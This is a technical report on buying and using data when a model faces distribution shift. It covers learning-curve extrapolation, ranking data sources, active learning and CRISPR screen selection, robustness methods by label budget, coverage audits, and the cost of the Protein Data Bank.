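The comparison somewhat favors learn-optimize-collect, because simple extrapolation adds no safety margin and so would miss about half of the targets even if its errors were equally likely in either direction. The results also depend heavily on the choice of curve. With a logarithmic curve instead of a power law, simple extrapolation met every target for the driving scenes at 55% above the minimum cost. Learn-optimize-collect with the same curve missed 12% of them and spent almost six times the minimum when it succeeded. But on ImageNet, simple extrapolation with the logarithmic curve led to purchases of about 25 times the minimum, and a buyer can't know in advance which of these cases applies.

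The method can start without any data of the new kind. In one test, researchers added a hundredth category, beavers, to a classifier trained on 99, and used the learning curve for dolphins to plan the first order of data. With one order, the method missed 8% of the targets, while simple extrapolation missed 89%. A laboratory could use the learning curve from an earlier assay in the same way, but it would probably get worse results, because the beaver and dolphin photographs came from the same collection.

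### Which source to buy from

With two kinds of data at different prices, learn-optimize-collect was less reliable. Some single orders were so large that successful runs averaged 43 times the minimum cost, even after the researchers removed the most extreme 1%. The method also needs labelled samples from each source to fit the curves.

Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Data quality or data quantity?*, rank sources before anyone has collected an outcome from them. Their data usefulness coefficient, $\rho^2$, is the share of a model's excess error on the target that a new dataset would remove. They treat the target distribution and each dataset as points in space. With one existing dataset and one candidate,

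$$\rho^2 = \text{correlation}^2(\text{target} - \text{current data},\ \text{new data} - \text{current data}).$$

The coefficient is high when adding the new data moves the training set towards the target. A dataset can therefore be close to the target and still be of little use. In one of the paper's examples, a team wants predictions for New York City and already has data from the whole United States. Data from other American cities looks more like New York, but adding it would move the team's training set in the wrong direction.

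The formula becomes simpler if the existing data comes from the target itself. Let $\delta$ measure the strength of the shift between the new source and the target. It then follows from the definition that $n$ examples from the new source are worth

$$\frac{1}{1/n + \delta}$$

target examples. Without a shift, each source example is worth one target example. With a shift, no amount of source data is worth more than $1/\delta$ target examples.

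Suppose source A costs $1 per example and has a $\delta$ of 0.02, while source B costs $4 per example and has a $\delta$ of 0.002. A budget of $100 buys the equivalent of 33 target examples from A or 24 from B, while $1,000 buys the equivalent of 48 from A or 167 from B. The better source depends on the budget, as it did in Ostapenko and colleagues' tests.

The buyer can estimate $\delta$ from the inputs alone. If both datasets have 100 examples, the squared difference between their averages for a standardised feature would be about $1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02$ by chance alone. If the squared difference averages 0.03 across many features, $\delta$ is about $0.03 - 0.02 = 0.01$, and the new data would remove a third of the excess error.

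This works only under what Zhang and Rothenhäusler call random shift, which assumes that many small, independent changes have made some parts of the population slightly more common and others slightly less. Because such changes don't tend to affect inputs more than answers, the size of the shift in the inputs predicts the size of the shift in the relation between input and answer. The assumption is plausible for gradual changes in California's population over ten years, for example, and Zhang and Rothenhäusler cite a study that assessed it with data from 650 studies at 65 sites.

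Zhang and Rothenhäusler's method fails when one systematic cause changes the answers. For DFT and laboratory energies of the same crystals, the estimated $\delta$ would be zero, and the coefficient would rate a calculation as highly as a measurement. In one of their simulations, the method beat buying from either of two sources alone once the samples were large enough. That simulation can't reveal this weakness because the answer was the sum of the inputs at every source.

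Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026), in *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*, make a different assumption. They divide the population into groups and assume that the answers within a group have the same distribution at every source. Only the mix of groups differs, and the buyer knows the mix. If $q(z)$ is the share of group $z$ in the target population and $\bar p(z)$ its share in the pooled sample of $n$ people, the effective sample size is

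$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\sum_z q(z)^2/\bar p(z)}.$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ when the pooled sample matches the target and is smaller otherwise. Harding and colleagues prove that when the budget is large, the best plan for estimating a population average is the one with the largest effective sample size the budget allows.

In one example, a team has $1,000 to estimate the average body mass index (BMI) in a state where 25% of adults are physically active. An urban clinic charges $1 per person, but 80% of its patients are active. A rural clinic charges $2 per person, and 25% of its patients are active, as in the state. The team can't tell who is active until after the measurement.

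| Plan | People measured | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Urban clinic only | 1,000 | 346 |
| Rural clinic only | 500 | 500 |
| Best mixture: 152 urban, 424 rural | 576 | 529 |

The team then has to average each group separately and weight each average by that group's share of the state. If the active group averages 24 and the inactive group 29, the weighted average is the correct 27.75, while a plain average of the best mixture would be about 27.0.

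The gain over the rural clinic alone is only 6%, so a team might reasonably prefer the simpler plan at these prices. The rural clinic's price matters more, because by the same formula the team should spend everything at the biased urban clinic once the rural clinic charges more than about $3.66 per person.

That advice can easily fail, because it assumes that inactive people are alike at both clinics. If inactive urban patients have an average BMI one point below that of inactive people statewide, the all-urban estimate is 0.75 points too low. That is nearly three times its standard error if individual BMIs have a standard deviation of 5. The mixture includes only about 30 inactive urban patients, so its estimate is off by less than 0.07 points.

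Errors in the assumed group shares matter less. If every share is within 5% of its true value, the estimate's error rises by at most about 30%. For prediction, Harding and colleagues show that excess error also depends on the effective sample size, but their upper bound is almost three times their lower bound in a two-group example like this one.

Hanneke and Kpotufe's adaptive algorithm collects labels from both the source and the target, so it doesn't need to estimate the strength of the shift, but it assumes that the same classifier is best for both. A practical compromise is to rank many sources by their inputs, then collect a few labels from the best two or three.

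### The loop behind active learning and Bayesian optimisation

Once a laboratory has a budget and a data source, it can use its results so far to choose the next experiment. It fits a model to the existing measurements, scores every untested candidate, measures the one with the highest score, adds the result to the data and repeats. In active learning, the aim is a more accurate model, so the score favours candidates whose measurements are expected to improve the model most. In Bayesian optimisation, the aim is to find the best candidate, such as the strongest alloy, and the model is only a tool for finding it.

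A common score for Bayesian optimisation is the upper confidence bound,

$$\text{score}(x) = \mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the prediction, $\sigma$ its uncertainty, and $\kappa$ a number that sets how much the laboratory values exploration. Suppose a model predicts that one catalyst will give a yield of 70%, with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another 65%, with an uncertainty of 8. With $\kappa = 1$ the scores are 72 and 73, so the laboratory tests the second catalyst although the model expects it to be worse.

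The score is only as good as $\sigma$. Yao, Dumitrascu and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization*, point out that exact uncertainties are out of reach for deep neural networks. The approximations are often expensive to compute and poorly calibrated when the inputs have many dimensions. Their alternative estimates how much each new measurement would improve a goal that the user has chosen, such as the error on a list of target inputs. The score is approximately

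$$g^{\top} H^{-1} s,$$

where $g$ describes how the goal changes with the model's parameters, $s$ how the new example would pull on those parameters, and $H$ how firmly the existing data holds them in place. A candidate scores highly if it moves the parameters in a useful direction that the existing data leaves loose.

Yao and colleagues report that the method matched the performance of standard methods with substantially fewer measurements in image and text classification, optimisation of noisy test functions, and tuning of neural networks. None of these tests involved a laboratory. The method also relies on a prediction of each candidate's result before it is measured, which comes from an ensemble, a set of models trained on resampled data. If all the models make the same mistake, the candidate's score will be wrong too.

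### Choosing genes in CRISPR screens

In September 2026, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues at the biotechnology company Genentech published a much larger test, *Biology-in-the-loop*. They collected 1,389 completed CRISPR screens, which use a gene-editing tool to perturb genes. A screen's hits are the genes whose disruption changes the behaviour under study. In each of ten rounds, a selection method could choose 100 genes and was then given their recorded results. By the end, it had tested about 5% of the roughly 20,000 genes.

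The researchers trained their own model, AssayFormer, on 1,349 screens from before 2021 and tested every method on 20 screens from after 2021. AssayFormer learns from old screens how the results of one round should change the choice of genes for the next. In the best combination, a general language model chooses the genes for the first three rounds and AssayFormer chooses them for the remaining seven. Enrichment is the number of hits found divided by the number expected from random choice.

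| Method | Enrichment |
|---|---|
| Probability-of-Hit, fitted to each screen from scratch | 2.4 |
| BioBO, a form of Bayesian optimisation fitted to each screen from scratch | 2.6 |
| Genes that were hits most often in earlier screens | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without seeing any results | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with results | 4.7 |
| AssayFormer | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, then AssayFormer | 5.7 |

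The best combination found 27.7% of all hits. A fixed list of frequent hits beat two adaptive methods that learned only from the current screen. However, the list was less useful than its score suggests, because 99% of the hits it found were genes that most cells need to survive, compared with 30% for the best combination. A biologist would usually know these genes already.

Most of the language model's success came from information it had before the campaign, since giving it the results raised its enrichment only from 4.4 to 4.7. AssayFormer made better use of results. In a screen for genes that control a particular inflammatory signal, it selected the next 100 genes after receiving the first 300 results. That batch contained 11 hits, compared with 7 when the researchers withheld the results.

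Edwards and colleagues measured the value of more training data by training 216 versions of AssayFormer on between 1 and 1,349 old screens. Enrichment more than doubled over this range and was still rising at the end. Changing the model's size almost 40-fold made little difference, so Sharipov and colleagues' objection to single-cell studies that vary only the data doesn't apply here.

AssayFormer did better when its initial description of each gene came from hits in earlier screens than when it came from text about the gene or from measurements of gene activity. The earlier screens didn't have to study the same behaviour as the new one. When the researchers removed all training screens in the same broad category as the test screen, enrichment fell only from 4.83 to 4.59. A thousand old screens on other questions could evidently replace some of the measurements in a new screen.

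The scores for the language models may be too high. Edwards and colleagues chose only test screens on which Gemini 3.1 Pro had already reached a minimum score in an earlier benchmark, which favours Gemini and the combination that starts with it. The language models' training data may also include publications about some of the test screens. AssayFormer's training data ends before 2021, so this problem doesn't affect it when used alone.

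Every result in the study comes from replaying old screens, without noise between repeated measurements. Edwards and colleagues say their methods still need testing in a live campaign. Such a test would need its own baseline, because nobody would know the total number of hits. A laboratory testing 1,000 genes could choose 200 of them at random as the baseline. If 2% of all genes are hits and the enrichment of 5.7 holds, it would find about 4 hits among the random genes and 91 among the other 800, which is a clear difference. It would find about 19 fewer hits than if the model chose all 1,000 genes, but the random genes would also give a fair estimate of the model's average error, which the genes chosen by the model can't provide.

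### Unfamiliar candidates and large batches

An ensemble gives a poor estimate of uncertainty when all of its members were trained on data from the same source. Suppose five networks trained on DFT calculations agree on a crystal's energy to within 10 meV per atom, but the laboratory value is 130 meV lower. Active learning that selects candidates by ensemble disagreement would skip this crystal, although measuring it would reveal the model's largest error. To catch such errors, a laboratory has to measure some candidates on which the networks agree.

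Bayesian optimisation has a related problem, because it searches for high predictions and some predictions are high only by mistake. If 1,000 candidates are equally good and the model's errors are independent, the highest prediction will be too high by about 3.2 times the typical error. Measuring that candidate corrects the mistake but takes one experiment. If each experiment lasts a month, a few such mistakes can take up most of a year.

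Laboratories also have to test in batches because each experiment takes a long time. Ten rounds of a four-to-six-day cell experiment take 40 to 60 days, not counting sequencing, while a single pooled screen of all 20,000 genes would take only four to six. At roughly $9 per gene for Perturb-seq, the ten rounds would cost about $9,000 and the full screen $180,000. Adaptive selection is therefore attractive when money is short or the experiment can't test thousands of genes at once. A laboratory that needs an answer within two weeks and can afford the full screen doesn't need a selection method.

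Within a batch, the highest-scoring candidates tend to resemble each other. If the model's errors on any two of them have a correlation of $r$, then $k$ measurements reveal as much about its average error as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent ones. For 100 measurements and a correlation of 0.1, that is about nine. Edwards and colleagues measured how many different biological pathways each batch covered. The effective number was 14.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18.4 for the best combination and 21.7 for random choice. Gemini found many hits in the early rounds, but its progress slowed later, possibly because it kept searching among similar genes. A laboratory that can run only two or three large batches should deliberately spread each one over different kinds of candidates, even if some of them have lower scores.

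### The assay-cost paradox

Eric Ma, who leads a data science team at the drug maker Moderna, doubts that many laboratories need a predictive model. In Drug Target Review's *Making science run at the speed of thought*, he argues that a laboratory with an expensive assay can't afford enough data to train a good model, while one with a cheap assay can test everything and doesn't need a model. He thinks models are useful only in a narrow range of cases, such as when an expensive assay has plenty of historical data, or when a team has a small dataset and handles its uncertainty carefully.

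The second half of the paradox holds only when the list of candidates is short. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 variants with one change, about 1.8 million with two and 1.1 billion with three. At one cent per test, measuring all the variants with one change would cost $19, those with two $18,000 and those with three $11 million. Even with a very cheap assay, researchers can't test every combination of changes, so they still need a method for choosing which ones to test.

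A weak model can save a lot of money when each test is expensive, although the first half assumes that a model must be accurate to be worth having. If 2% of candidates are hits and a test costs $9, random testing costs $450 per hit. A method with an enrichment of only 2.4, the lowest in the table, reduces this to about $190 and saves $13,000 over 50 hits. If a test cost 9 cents, the same method would save $130, which would not pay for the time to set it up.

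Pre-trained models weaken the paradox further because they can rank candidates before the laboratory has tested any. With a budget of 30 tests, random choice would find 0.6 hits on average. Gemini achieved an enrichment of 4.4 without seeing any results, which would give about 2.6 hits if it held for so few tests. AssayFormer shows that data from other assays can also replace part of the missing results. Both approaches depend on earlier studies of similar questions. A new kind of chemistry or cell may have no relevant text or earlier assays, and the paradox then still largely applies.

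Ma also warns about problems with historical data. An assay's results can drift over ten years as the people, machines and software behind it change. Many company databases keep only a summary such as the IC50, the concentration of a drug that halves some biological activity. Without the raw measurements and the controls from the same day, nobody can correct for the drift afterwards. Such drift is a concept shift that can't be detected from the inputs. AssayFormer's data is probably less affected, because it records only whether each gene was a hit in its own screen.

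A laboratory can check for drift by remeasuring some old compounds. If a single measurement has a standard deviation of 0.3 on a logarithmic scale, remeasuring ten compounds gives the average difference between old and new results to within about 0.13. That is enough to detect a twofold change in the IC50, which is 0.3 on the same scale. If the assay changed several times, the laboratory needs to remeasure compounds from each period, and it may find that only the most recent data is worth using.

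## Robustness methods that need few or no new labels

Some methods improve a model under shift without a large targeted experiment. They make up for missing target labels with assumptions about the shift, and these assumptions must be stronger when there are fewer labels. For example, ten remeasured compounds are too few to retrain a model, but they can correct the readings of an assay if we assume it now reads too high by a constant amount.

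### Thousands of labels: retraining

With thousands of target labels, a buyer can fine-tune the whole model, and can also use the labels to find which cheap source examples are worth learning from. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) tested this in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* on reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer. Their source data was 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. The target data was comparisons of answers to science, mathematics and coding questions, labeled by qualified people or automatic checks.

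The method gives each source example $z_i$ a weight $w_i$ and trains the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. It finds the weights as follows:

1. Set every weight to 1 and train on the source data for part of a run, such as a tenth.
2. Measure the loss on the target examples.
3. Calculate how that loss would have changed if each source example had counted slightly more. This derivative, the metagradient, takes into account every training step in that part of the run.
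4. Raise the weights of examples that reduce the target loss, lower the weights of those that increase it, and continue. At the end of the run, restart the model but keep the weights.

Unweighted training on all the source data gave a loss of 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 from random guessing on this task. Weighting reduced the loss to 0.557. In a separate comparison, weighting reached 0.578, while the best method that discards the least useful examples reached 0.619.

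At every label budget, the best results came from using 250 target comparisons to set the weights and training on the rest. The smallest budget was about 1,700 comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how best to use a budget of only 250.

Weighting also made cheap synthetic labels useful. A language model's labels agreed with the human ones 68% of the time. Without weighting, adding 110,000 of them to 45,000 human labels did not improve results. With learned weights, the mixture gave the best result. On a pool of 77,000 comparisons, the method reached a loss of 0.635 after about 58 GPU-hours, or roughly $120 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. Weights learned with a small model also improved models up to 14 times larger.

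Driss and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear model, that a few target labels can be enough to choose source data even when they are far too few to learn the relation directly. In their example, half of the source labels have a small bias linked to an irrelevant feature. As the source data grows, the error of fine-tuning stays above a fixed level, while the error of weighting the source examples falls to zero with as few as four target examples. The proof assumes a search through every subset of a given size, which the practical method only approximates. It also requires some source examples to follow the target relation, so if every DFT energy in a database were 130 meV too high, no choice of weights would remove the bias.

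### Tens to hundreds of labels: refitting and recalibrating

A few hundred labels are usually too few to retrain millions of parameters safely, but they can refit a network's last layer, which combines the features that the earlier layers compute. The method became popular through Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. One test used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, in which most waterbirds appeared in front of water, so ordinary networks relied on the background. The method has four steps:

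1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. Collect a small labelled set with equal numbers of waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land.
4. Pass these photographs through the frozen layers and fit a new last layer to the resulting features.

The background no longer predicts the bird in the balanced set, so the new layer gives the background little weight. The method achieved the best results on popular benchmarks at the time, and refitting a large network took only minutes on one GPU.

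Later researchers found that refitting could help even when the new set seemed as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Refitting gave no improvement when the new set had exactly the same balance of groups as the training data, and large improvements when the balance was better. On two benchmarks, accuracy for the worst-off group after refitting correlated above 0.9 with the accuracy from ordinary training on equally balanced data of the same size. The experiments did not support the researchers' initial hypothesis that features behave differently on examples the network has already seen.

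The main expense is therefore finding the rare combinations. If 2% of photographs show a waterbird on land, collecting 50 of them takes about 2,500 random photographs. One variant avoids labelling the backgrounds by giving more weight to examples that the original model gets wrong. The weight is proportional to $e^{-\gamma p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the example's label and $\gamma$ is a setting. With $\gamma = 5$, an example with $p = 0.05$ counts 90 times as much as one with $p = 0.95$. Mislabelled examples also gain weight, so this variant needs accurate labels.

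Refitting fails when the last layer no longer contains the useful feature. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore selected features from all layers in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, which significantly improved accuracy for the worst-off group on several benchmarks. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), the final layers of a vision network worked well for flower photographs, which resemble its training data, but intermediate layers became more useful as the shift grew. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) attributes the final layers' decline to the mismatch between pre-training data and new data.

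Refitting only the last layer can greatly reduce performance on medical images. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) reports that this method needed the fewest resources but had the lowest AUC of all the strategies tested, 59.5%, where 50% is chance. For cases with very few labels, *FACT* (2026) proposes refitting the last layer, then fine-tuning the whole network, and finally fitting a small new classifier to the network's features.

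Tens of labels are enough for recalibration, which corrects a model's confidence without changing its answers. A common method divides the log-odds $z$ of each prediction by a single number $T$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}.$$

Suppose a model is 95% confident in a set of predictions, but only 80% of them are correct on the target data. Setting the temperature $T$ to about 2.1 reduces the stated confidence to 80%. If the 80% accuracy is estimated from 100 labels, it is uncertain by about 4 percentage points, so $T$ could reasonably be anywhere from 1.8 to 2.6. The correction doesn't change how many mistakes the model makes, but it helps users judge when to expect them.

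Practitioners can instead use the same labels to choose between existing models, although 50 labels reveal only large differences between them. The tabular tasks described earlier used thousands of target-like rows for this.

### Unlabelled inputs only

Without target labels, the buyer has to assume what stays the same. One such assumption is label shift, where the classes become more or less common but the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. It is reasonable when a disease spreads and its symptoms don't change.

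Suppose 10% of patients in the source data have the disease, and a classifier flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. At a new hospital, it flags 31% of all patients. If $q$ is the share who are sick there, then

$$0.8\,q + 0.1\,(1-q) = 0.31,$$

so $q$ is 0.3. The hospital can retrain the classifier on the source data with a weight of $0.3/0.1 = 3$ for each sick patient and $0.7/0.9 \approx 0.78$ for each healthy one.

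With only 100 new patients, the flagged share is uncertain by nearly 5 percentage points, which makes $q$ uncertain by nearly 7. If the classifier instead flagged 50% of the sick and 40% of the healthy, $q$ would be uncertain by about 50 points. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues therefore apply only part of the estimated correction when data is scarce (*Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, 2019). On two datasets of small images, partial correction improved accuracy by at least 10% over both full correction and no correction when there were few target inputs.

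The calculation can't show whether the assumption is wrong. The classifier would also flag 31% of patients if the disease were no more common than before but a new scanner had raised the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 26%. The weights would then make the classifier flag even more healthy people.

Under covariate shift, pseudo-labels can help choose how strongly to smooth a model. In the procedure that Weill and Wang analyse, described earlier, the pseudo-labels must be probabilities. If an outcome has a 60% chance, replacing 0.6 with a definite "yes" would favour a model that predicts 99% over one that correctly predicts 60%. The model that produces the pseudo-labels should also do little smoothing, because its random errors mostly average out over many target inputs, while a systematic error would favour candidates that share it. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image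 Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) also uses pseudo-labels, to choose between pre-trained models for medical images.

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model while people are already using it. *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (2025) presents a version for image-text models that leaves the network's weights unchanged. In outline, it works like this:

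1. Convert each new image into the network's features and make a first guess at the probability of each class.
2. Represent each class as a bell-shaped cloud of features, and move the centres of the clouds towards the new images that probably belong to them.
3. Assign each image to the class whose cloud fits it best, taking the first guess into account.

With an older version of CLIP, this method averaged 50.82% accuracy on naturally shifted images when it received them one at a time, and 51.51% when it could use them all at once. An earlier method that also used all the images reached about 44%. The new method again ranked first on artificially corrupted images, but its accuracy was only 14.81%. This kind of adaptation starts from the model's own predictions, so if most of them are wrong, the clouds can move towards the wrong images.

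### What a labelled audit can guarantee

Some users need a guarantee more than higher accuracy. A prediction set is a list of plausible answers, and its coverage is how often the list contains the true one. Average coverage can be high even when the lists almost always omit one class. In one image test in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026), lists built from source data contained the true answer for 98.1% of target images overall but only 19.2% of those in the worst class.

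The usual method scores how poorly each class $c$ fits an input, then lists every class whose score is at most a threshold $q_c$. For 90% coverage of class $c$, $q_c$ must be at least as high as the scores for $c$ on 90% of the inputs that belong to it. Under an unrestricted shift, we can't identify those scores from unlabelled inputs because we don't know which inputs belong to $c$.

Suppose 10% of the scans at a new hospital look unfamiliar, and the classifier gives them a poor score for disease $c$. Another 5% look familiar and show the disease. The unfamiliar scans might all come from healthy patients, or they might all show the disease in a new form. The unlabelled scans are identical in both cases. In the second case, two thirds of the patients with the disease have unfamiliar scans, so 90% coverage requires listing the disease for at least 85% of those scans. A method without labels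 must do the same in the first case, where all of those listings are false alarms.

Han and colleagues show that this argument applies to every label-free method, including randomised ones, unless we also assume some limit on the shift. Without labels, the only way to be safe is to make the lists longer, and a list of every disease would be completely safe but useless.

A labelled audit avoids the problem. The user fixes the model, collects $m$ labelled target examples of each class, and sorts the scores of their true classes. The user then sets each class's threshold at one of these scores, high enough that coverage is very unlikely to fall below $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted miss rate. With $K$ classes and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, each threshold has at most a $\delta/(2K)$ chance of being too low. The factor of 2 reserves half of $\delta$ for thresholds that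 are too high.

Take three classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, so that each threshold may be too low with probability $0.05/6 \approx 0.0083$. The safest finite choice is the highest of the $m$ scores. It is too low only if all $m$ scores fall below the true 90% point, which has probability $0.9^m$. The audit therefore needs

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(0.05/6)}{\ln 0.9} \approx 45.4,$$

or 46 labels per class and 138 in total. With fewer labels for a class, the audit has to include that class in every list.

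These 46 labels guarantee coverage but make the lists longer than necessary, because a threshold at the highest of 46 scores covers about 98% of the class on average. Keeping the coverage of all three classes between 90% and 95% would take roughly 600 labels per class, by a normal approximation. The minimum number of labels per class for finite thresholds grows slowly with the number of classes, reaching 74 for 60 classes.

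Rare classes require many more labels if the user can't select examples by class. If one of the three classes makes up 2% of cases, finding 46 examples of it takes 2,300 random labels on average. The bound that Han and colleagues prove for random sampling requires 5,300.

Their test used 60 human actions performed by people absent from the source data. With 79 labels per class, the audit's lists were 4.4 times as long as those from ordinary thresholds set with the same labels, and with 149 they were still 2.25 times as long. The ordinary thresholds did not guarantee coverage for every class, however. With 19 target labels per class, they covered the weakest tenth of classes less well than thresholds from the source data did (75.7% against 79.3%), and they needed about 42 per class to catch up.

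Source thresholds thus worked fairly well for new people but failed on data from a different collection with different sensors. In that case, the lists contained the right action only half the time, and almost never for the worst class. A user could not have known from the source thresholds which result to expect.

### Nothing from the target

Sometimes the buyer has no target inputs because nobody knows yet where the model will be used. More diverse source data can help. For example, training on other artistic styles improved recognition of sketches. For robots, simulation can supply some of that variety.

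Invariance methods, such as invariant risk minimisation, use differences between the sources. Suppose a lesion's texture gives the right diagnosis for 75% of patients at each of two hospitals, while a mark left by the scanner is right for 90% at one and 70% at the other. The mark is right 80% of the time on the pooled data, so ordinary training would produce a model that relies on it. An invariance method adds a penalty when the relation between a feature and the diagnosis differs between hospitals, so its model would rely on the texture instead. If the mark is right only 30% of the time at a third hospital, the texture is much better there. But if the mark had been right 80% of the time at both original hospitals, the method would not have penalised it.

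*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs data from only one source. Standard training of a last layer penalises large weights. This favours features that vary a lot, because a small weight on them has a large effect. Misleading features such as backgrounds often have this advantage. Whitening removes it by transforming the features to have equal variance and no correlation before fitting the layer.

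They tested whitening on artificial data with a useful feature and a misleading one that was five times larger. The misleading feature matched the answer 90% of the time in training and 50% in the test. Whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy when there were fewer noise features than training examples (1,000), and still did much better than ordinary training when there were more. For these settings, their formula for the large-dataset limit gives the useful feature 46 times as much influence as the misleading one. But this ratio depends on both features having very little noise. If the noise were ten times larger, the formula would give a ratio of only 1.7, and the model would still rely heavily on the misleading feature.

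Built-in physical knowledge can also replace some data. In *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction*, Fu, Omee and Hu (2024) described each chemical element by nine properties, such as electronegativity and atomic volume, instead of by an arbitrary code. They trained models on materials with low property values and tested them on those with the highest. The physical description reduced the average error for the formation energies of perovskites, a family of crystals, from 1.19 to 1.11 eV per atom, compared with about 0.06 on ordinary test materials. For refractive index, it raised the error from 3.22 to 3.55. In all of these tests on extreme values, $R^2$ was negative, meaning the predictions were less accurate than predicting the average test value for every material.

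In Li and colleagues' tests, physical descriptions helped with elements missing from the training data, but they don't give a model a way to predict values outside the range of that data. A better theory of the property itself can do more. Reents and colleagues halved the error without new measurements by using a more accurate form of DFT.

If none of this makes the model reliable enough, it can abstain and leave difficult cases to a person or an experiment. When a wrong prediction costs $5,000 and a test costs $500, the model should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds $500/5{,}000$, or 10%. The saving depends on estimating that chance accurately. If the model estimates a 5% risk for cases where the target error rate is 30%, it will answer them at an expected loss of $1,500 each, three times the price of the test. Sending every input unlike the source data to the laboratory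 would catch some of these cases but miss concept shift in familiar inputs.

### Using the same labels for training, selection and auditing

Target labels can be used to train a model, choose between models or evaluate the chosen model. Using the same labels for all three makes the results look better than they are. For example, the last layer of an image network may take 2,048 features as input, so a new last layer trained on 300 target labels can usually fit them perfectly even if it does badly on other target examples.

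Choosing the model that scores best on a set of labels also biases its score upward, even if none of the candidates was trained on those labels. Suppose 20 models are all 80% accurate, and a buyer compares them on 100 labels. If their errors are independent, the best score will average about 87%. The chosen model may still be a good one, but its expected accuracy is 80%.

Driss and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tuned the weights of their 155,577 source examples on 3,000 target examples, a curated set of Arena comparisons on specialised questions. The first few adjustments reduced the loss on separate test data, but later ones increased it because the weights had begun to fit peculiarities of the 3,000 examples. The researchers could see this because they had kept separate labels for setting the weights, deciding when to stop and measuring the final result.

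A coverage audit depends even more on separate labels. A model trained on the audit examples will usually give their true classes better scores than it gives the true classes of new examples. The thresholds will then be too low, and the coverage guarantee will no longer hold.

With 300 labels in three equal classes, a buyer could reserve 138 for the audit, use 112 to refit the last layer and keep 50 to choose between versions. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the labels and tests on the rest, would let the buyer use the same 162 labels for both refitting and choosing, but the audit set must stay separate. Retraining on all 300 labels after the audit might produce a better model, but the thresholds would need a new audit. A buyer with only 100 labels couldn't audit all three classes, but could use 50 to estimate overall accuracy to within about 6 percentage points and the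 other 50 to recalibrate the model.

The table gives the methods that each label budget allows.

| Target labels | Type of shift | Feasible methods | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | Covariate or concept shift | Fine-tuning; weighting source examples by their effect on target loss | The model or the weights overfit the target examples |
| Hundreds | Misleading features, such as backgrounds | Refitting the last layer on balanced groups | The last layer has lost the useful feature |
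| About 50 or more per class | Any, if the audit examples come from the conditions of use | Audit of coverage for each class | Lists are very long, especially when labels are few |
| Tens | Constant offset or wrong confidence | Recalibration; choosing between a few very different models | The model still ranks cases wrongly |
| None, but target inputs | Covariate shift | Reweighting inputs; pseudo-labels; test-time adaptation | Target inputs have no counterpart in the source, or wrong guesses reinforce themselves |
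| None, but target inputs | Label shift | Reweighting classes | A changed relation looks like a change in class frequencies |
| None, and no target inputs | Variation already present between sources | Diverse training; invariance methods | A misleading feature is equally reliable in every source |
| None, and no target inputs | Changes that known physics describes | Physical descriptions; more accurate simulation | The target lies outside the range where the knowledge helps |
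| None, and no target inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Abstention | The model is confident and wrong, or abstains too often |

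## Case records of what experimental datasets cost in money and time

When these methods don't make a model reliable enough, somebody has to pay for new measurements. A few large datasets have published figures for how much money and how many years they took.

### The Protein Data Bank

The best-documented example is the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a free archive of the measured three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. It opened in 1971 and held 10,000 structures by 1999, 100,000 by 2014 and more than 230,000 by early 2025 (Berman and Burley, *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, 2025). Scientists deposited over 20,000 structures in 2025 (CSA Trust, *Milestone*, 2026).

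The published figures estimate the cost of measuring all the structures again, which may differ from what laboratories originally spent. RCSB PDB's *Impact*, from the organisation that runs the archive's American branch, assumes $100,000 for each of more than 200,000 structures, or over $20 billion in total. It also cites a 2017 analysis that estimated $12 billion. FAS's *AI for science*, an interview with Tom Kalil about science funding, gives $15 billion, *PDBe and PDBe‐KB* gives about $19 billion, and another RCSB PDB page gives more than $23 billion. The estimates have risen largely because the archive has grown, so they are poor evidence that $100,000 is the right price.

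Estimates of the cost of determining structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB) vary widely. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* (2014) put the cost of redetermining nearly 90,000 structures at $1 billion to $10 billion, and gave about $70,000 per structure for high-throughput projects. *Black-box data* (Naef and Bronstein, 2026) cites an estimate of up to $50 billion for 230,000 structures, or up to roughly $217,000 each.

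Replacement cost also overstates the price of a training set, because many of the structures are near-repeats. The archive has more than 4,600 structures of proteins from the virus that causes COVID-19, and over 700 of a single HIV enzyme. Drug designers had good reasons to measure them all, but a training set for a structure predictor could leave most of them out.

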